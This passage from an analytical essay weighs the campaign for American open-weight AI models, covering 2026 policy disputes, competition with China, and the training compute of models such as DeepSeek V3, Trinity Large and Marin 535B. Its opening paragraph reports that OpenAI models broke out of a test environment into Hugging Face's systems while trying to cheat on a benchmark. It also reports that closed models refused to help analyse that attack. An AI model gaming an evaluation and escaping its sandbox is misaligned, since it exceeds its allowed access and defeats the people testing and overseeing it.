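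An incident in July 2026 gave both sides evidence. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because of their security rules, so the company used open models it could run itself. The incident shows that closed models can cause serious damage and that defenders sometimes need open ones, but also what an attacker might do with an open model of similar ability.

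Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages. A developer would first give access to a limited group, including security specialists, so that they could fix weaknesses. It would then open a monitored service to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. Until the weights were published, customers could adapt the model but not download it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach. Staged release would let an American laboratory pursue most of the campaign's goals, but perhaps not on the campaign's schedule. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence should be enough to move from one stage to the next.

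Some people who take the danger seriously still oppose an immediate ban. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that criminals would misuse open models and that governments would restrict them after the first serious incident. He thought an early ban would use up too much of safety advocates' political capital and probably fail. His argument depends on a small disaster coming before a very large one, and he acknowledged that bioterrorism might not follow that pattern.

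### Competition with China as a reason for release

Other objections concern the campaign's reasoning about China. They come from the wider debate over open models, not from responses to ATOM.

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the worst case might be a secret model made for the Chinese army. By this reasoning, restricting China's access to chips would help, but publishing American models would not. Lambert is mostly concerned with whose models researchers and companies build on, and an American open model could help with that even if it did nothing about military power.

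Public releases can also help rivals. An American company can already learn lawfully from a Chinese open model, as Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out, while the makers of GPT and Claude forbid similar use of their models' outputs. A strong American open model would be just as useful to Chinese laboratories, and a fully open one would be more useful still. DeepSeek or Moonshot would learn little from a model two years behind the frontier, but they could learn a lot from a world-leading one released with its full recipe.

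The cost of training is another difficulty. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers can build open-source software by giving their time, but training a model also requires expensive hardware and energy. Chinese developers may have saved some of that money through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But Chan (2026) argues in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that distillation alone cannot explain how close Chinese models have come to the American frontier. If he is right, stopping distillation would not remove the competition.

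### The 2026 dispute over restrictions

By the summer of 2026, Lambert was trying to prevent restrictions on open models as well as calling for new models. In a June article, he and Xu argued that limits aimed at China would hurt American start-ups and push other countries towards Chinese models. Lambert and Xu published the article themselves after several media outlets declined it.

On 12 July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that the government would ban or indefinitely delay open models well above the level of GPT-5.5 or China's GLM-5.2, probably within six months. He argued that a ban in the United States alone would not stop criminals from using a model that remained available elsewhere, and that only a global agreement could limit open models. As a short-term remedy, he wanted an American company to release a comparable open model, so that such models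 would no longer seem a purely Chinese problem.

He also accused Anthropic of trying to use the government against its competitors. Anthropic had complained that Chinese companies were distilling its models, and Lambert thought the policies it wanted would amount to banning nearly all Chinese open models.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 that month made the argument more urgent, because the model came close to the best American ones. The Open Source Initiative described reports that Washington was considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order. On 24 July, technology companies published the letter that Microsoft hosts, urging the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, which is also a goal of ATOM. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including Lambert's Interconnects AI.

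Google and OpenAI signed despite selling mostly closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Each side has a commercial interest, Anthropic in closed models and Nvidia in open ones.

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that in biology an attacker might be able to make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years to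 develop and distribute.

Lambert and Amodei agreed that a US ban on Chinese models would not stop bad actors. They disagreed more about distillation. Mandatory testing could also block some open releases in practice, depending on what happens to models that fail, which Amodei did not specify.

In August, the US government took a softer line than Lambert had feared. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported from unnamed sources that the government's new voluntary review would not cover open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as covering models from American companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report that drew on American coverage, said that open models could still face review if their abilities increased sharply.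 A model as strong as the campaign calls for might therefore lose the exemption.

The exemption also brought no new support. Later that month the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). By mid-October the government had still not published the review framework, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

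## What American laboratories have built since August 2025

The campaign asks for clusters of at least 10,000 leading GPUs. DeepSeek published enough about V3, Lambert's target model in July 2025, for readers to check whether a laboratory needs that many.

### The cost of 10,000 GPUs

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, and pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, took less than two months. The proposed cluster of 10,000 GPUs could do the same training in 279 hours, or about 12 days, assuming equal performance per chip. It could repeat the training about 31 times a year, so its main use would be experiments and repeated attempts. The ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry*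 similarly describes the cluster as an entry point for "rapid iteration concurrent to large-scale training".

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives V3 a training cost of $5.6 million. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs cost about $175 million a year, or $350 million over two years. This is within the $100 million to $500 million that Lambert estimated in July 2025, though his figure also had to cover staff and data. The $2 rate may now be too low, since *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) describes computing power as very scarce.

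The campaign calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out earlier research and experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82% of a training effort. If that was true of V3, the whole project needed about 15.5 million GPU-hours, worth $31 million. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs could do that work in about two months, and DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs could do it in about ten months. A laboratory with two years to match V3, as in Lambert's July plan, could probably manage with a fifth of the proposed cluster. A laboratory trying to keep up with rivals that release a new model every few months has more reason to want all 10,000 GPUs.

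### Trinity Large and the 10,000-GPU threshold

Arcee AI, which Lambert has advised since June 2026, built the 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large with far fewer resources. The model uses 13 billion of its parameters for each token. Arcee says that all the models it built in 2025 cost about $20 million together, including salaries, data and computing (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). At $2 per GPU-hour, that sum would rent 10,000 GPUs for six weeks.

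Arcee pretrained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips and post-trained it on 1,152 H100s, according to Atkins (2026), in *Trinity-Large-Thinking*. The campaign counts in H100s, and a B300 does perhaps 2 to 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so the pretraining cluster was equivalent to roughly 4,000 to 5,000 H100s. Arcee saved money by first building two smaller models, which the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes as steps for checking the data, design and training recipe.

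The campaign's text calls 10,000 GPUs the "entry point" for training a range of models up to 600 billion parameters or more. Trinity Large falls well inside that range, so the figure is too high as a minimum, though it may be reasonable for a laboratory that wants to lead. Atkins wrote that Arcee, given its budget and schedule, had not expected to build the best open coding model. It focused on agents instead, and the finished model came second to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on PinchBench, a test of agent tasks. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Fortune that the company was still trying to catch up with Chinese open models. In September 2026 Arcee raised more money, reportedly at least $150 million, which is close to a year's rent for 10,000 GPUs.

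Better methods can also reduce the need for chips. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the American company Magic, describes a base model (one with no post-training) that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model using about $500,000 of computation, about a fiftieth as much. Magic then spent about $4 million training a larger model, which beat every open base model the company tested at predicting unseen text and code. These results concern only pretraining. They also followed a long period of research into efficiency, which is the kind of work the campaign wants the GPUs for.

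### Releases by large companies

Most of the large American open models since August 2025 have come from companies that paid for them out of their own funds.

| Model | Released | Parameters | What is public | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 120 billion, 5 billion active | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | November 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Weights, data, code, checkpoints | Apache 2.0 |
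| Trinity Large (Arcee) | January 2026 (preview) | 400 billion, 13 billion active | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | Early 2026 | 100–250 billion | Weights, much of the data | Nvidia's own |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | About 1 trillion | Weights | Revenue-sharing |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), or about nine days on the cluster the ATOM Project calls for. It became the most popular American open model of its size, but OpenAI has not released the data or code used to train it.

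Nvidia has gone further, publishing much of its training data along with a series of Nemotron models. Magic's measurements suggest that Nvidia has caught up with DeepSeek in pretraining. The base model of Nemotron 3 Ultra predicted unseen code and research papers almost exactly as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro's and did better on mathematical reasoning. Lambert was less impressed with the finished models, writing in November 2026 that Nemotron had the right ambition and strong people but did not yet merit the words "mission accomplished". Nvidia announced the next model in the series, Nemotron 4 Super, on 1 December.

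Amazon released Ergo on the same day. In *Podcast #21* (2026), Lambert put Ergo's score on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index at about 38, compared with the low 40s for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. He called it the best result for an American open-weight model in some time. Ergo's revenue-sharing licence and acceptable-use policy make it less permissive than gpt-oss or Trinity. Lambert wondered whether such licences earn developers enough to last. If they did, companies would have a reason to keep publishing weights without outside funding, but the models would be less open than the campaign wants.

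Meta, the campaign's "lone runner", returned to open weights in October 2026, when several other American companies were also releasing open models. Meta did not regain the lead, as Ergo was the best American open-weight model on the index Raschka used in December. The previous leader was Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November.

### Fully open models and public money

None of these companies has released a model of this size with everything that Lambert asked for in July 2025. Prominent models from other countries are no more complete, since none of the sixteen releases that Mozilla examined met its standard for training data. Ai2 publishes its data, so Mozilla either left Olmo out of the sixteen or applied a stricter standard than Ai2 does.

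Full openness lets researchers trace an ability in Olmo 3 back to the training stage at which it appeared, because Ai2 released the base model and checkpoints from each stage. Alibaba never published a base model for Qwen 3 32B. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model came close to Qwen 3 32B after training on a sixth as many tokens. However, Olmo 3 is about a twentieth of DeepSeek V3's size, so it doesn't meet the July target either.

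Ai2's OMAI award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia is worth $152 million, including $77 million from Nvidia. That would rent 10,000 GPUs for a little less than a year. The first cluster of B300s came online in May 2026. Ai2 said it designed the cluster around sharing and reuse and did not rely on "raw scale", whereas Lambert had argued in August 2025 for concentrating chips. Early results from the programme include a more data-efficient version of Olmo and an 8-billion-parameter model that understands video. These are useful for research but far smaller than V3.

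### Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

The closest attempt at Lambert's original goal comes from Marin, a project that David Hall and Percy Liang began at Stanford in 2024. Marin's full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a nonprofit founded that year to bring advanced AI to universities. In August 2026, the engineers started training a model comparable in size to V3. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife, Lori, provided the chips.

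Engineers commonly estimate the computation in a training run as 6 × active parameters × tokens. Each token requires about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights.

| | DeepSeek V3 | Marin 535B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 535 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 23 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 18 trillion |
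| Estimated operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 768 GB200s |

By this estimate, Marin used about three-quarters as much computation as DeepSeek. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure, a planned total of 2.7 × 10²⁴, partly because Marin then planned to use 18.75 trillion tokens.

Marin finished pretraining on 5 November 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). This was nearly four weeks ahead of the 1 December date in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026). The run took about 80 days on GB200 chips. Each is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Marin used the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s, a fifth of what the campaign recommends. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that training reached only 21.5% of the chips' theoretical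 speed.

Open Athena had also published a prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many kinds of sources. The team based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller and treated it as a lower bound because it planned to improve the model during training. Two earlier Marin models had finished within 1% of similar forecasts, and in September, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the new run was matching its predictions. It is unclear whether the finished model beat the Paloma forecast. Even if it did, this would mainly show that the team can predict how its training will go, not that it can compete with DeepSeek or Moonshot.

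Marin's smaller model, Snowball, suggests that competing will be hard. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places it level with gpt-oss and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer attributes part of the difficulty to post-training, because little good reinforcement learning data is public and the open software is immature. Other young companies buy private data and build their own software, but Marin wants to keep everything open. Lambert's July target included both DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model, R1. Marin has pretrained a model of about V3's scale eight months before his two-year deadline, but it still needs post-training to make it comparable to R1.

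Marin benefited greatly from other groups' openness. Held (2026) explains in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that its data pipeline started with 152 public datasets, with most of the text coming from a handful of open-source laboratories. The team tested its methods on two earlier mixture-of-experts models, which took only about 9% as much computation as the final run. That is a much smaller share for preliminary work than Ai2's 82%, though it leaves out Marin's many smaller experiments. The comparison supports one of the campaign's main arguments, that published research saves the next laboratory from repeating it. It also suggests that an organisation able to build on such research may not need 10,000 GPUs.

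Dial describes the aim as approaching the frontier, where a slightly weaker model is still valuable, rather than becoming users' first choice, where a model is worth little unless it is among the best. Lambert's July and August plans differ in almost the same way. Marin's run is good evidence that the July plan was feasible, but it provides little evidence about whether an American laboratory could achieve the August one.

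### Whether the campaign caused any of this

Much of this work was under way before the campaign began. OpenAI must have trained gpt-oss before August 2025, because it released the model the day after Lambert's text appeared. Ai2 had been publishing Olmo models since 2024. Marin had already released an 8-billion-parameter model and was training a 32-billion-parameter one that summer, with one person running it on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). The NSF agreement for OMAI is numbered 2413244. The first two digits of such numbers give the fiscal year of the application, so Ai2 had probably applied in 2024.

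Atkins dates Arcee's decision to build large American open models to around July 2025, almost exactly when Lambert published his first essay. The main reason Atkins gives is that businesses need models they can own, and he doesn't mention Lambert or the campaign.

ATOM is more likely to have influenced the later projects, but their backers do not credit it either. Hall says Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten because of Open Athena's support, and also thanks the Huang foundation for a grant of computing power. Huang said that researchers need large models they can "build, study, and understand". Lambert makes the same scientific argument, but many researchers had made it before him. Liang co-founded Marin and signed the ATOM campaign, but his work on Marin came first.

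Amazon's reasons are also similar to the campaign's. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive told investors that customers wanted to control their own models and worried about long-term dependence on China. But Lambert said that Ergo "totally came out of nowhere", and he would probably have been less surprised if the campaign had helped to persuade Amazon. Amazon also has a commercial motive. It makes its own AI chips and rents out computing power, and a good free model gives customers more reason to use both.

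A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek's success prompted both the campaign and many of the projects. The White House had also endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan shortly before the August text came out, and the text cites the plan with approval. The campaign may have helped by collecting figures and giving supporters a shared argument, but there is no good evidence that any of these models exists because of it.

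### Lambert's later views

Lambert's expectations have fallen since August 2025. In an October 2026 essay about benchmarks, he accepted that open models trailed on scientific tests and wrote that "the value proposition was never to compete truly at the frontier". He now sees two main uses for open models, which are making common AI tasks as cheap as the hardware allows and letting companies own models they have adapted to their private data. Neither use requires a model that beats the best closed ones, but he expects both to take a very long time.

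However, in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, published on 14 November, Lambert called for "a truly frontier open model player in the US" because he feared that a serious incident involving an open model would lead to hasty regulation. He thought only a strong American developer could give the field lasting protection.

In the same essay, Lambert changed his account of what such a developer needs. According to the campaign's text, America already has the talent, computing power and money, and only has to put them in the right place. By November, Lambert agreed "completely" with Dylan Patel, a signatory of the campaign, that the obstacle was talent, not money. Patel argued that the most skilled people mostly work at a few closed laboratories, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have at times fallen behind Chinese developers despite spending more. If this is right, a grant of 10,000 GPUs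 would not be enough to produce a leading open model, though it might help attract the right people, since researchers want to work where they can run large experiments.

### Dependence on Nvidia and a few other sponsors

Lambert wrote the November essay because Huang had resigned from Nvidia two days earlier. Lambert expected much of Nvidia's funding for open models to stop. Nvidia builds Nemotron, supplied about half of the OMAI money and is buying Hugging Face. Marin's largest run depended on Huang's family foundation, which is separate from Nvidia but also subject to his interests.

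Huang's departure lasted less than two weeks. The board voted on 22 November to bring him back and announced his return the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Restores Jensen Huang as CEO After 11-Day Leadership Gap* (2026). *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that information from the US government had satisfied the board that he was not a national security risk. An independent investigation continues. The immediate reason for Lambert's alarm is gone, but American open models still rely heavily on one company and its chief executive.

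Nvidia has a business reason to continue. Lambert points out that a few giant customers could design their own chips and reduce Nvidia's profits, so the company gains from having many smaller developers. He named the heads of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as the most likely alternative sponsors. Amazon released Ergo 17 days later, but it had closed its advanced AI laboratory only in July, so it is hard to know how long its support will last.
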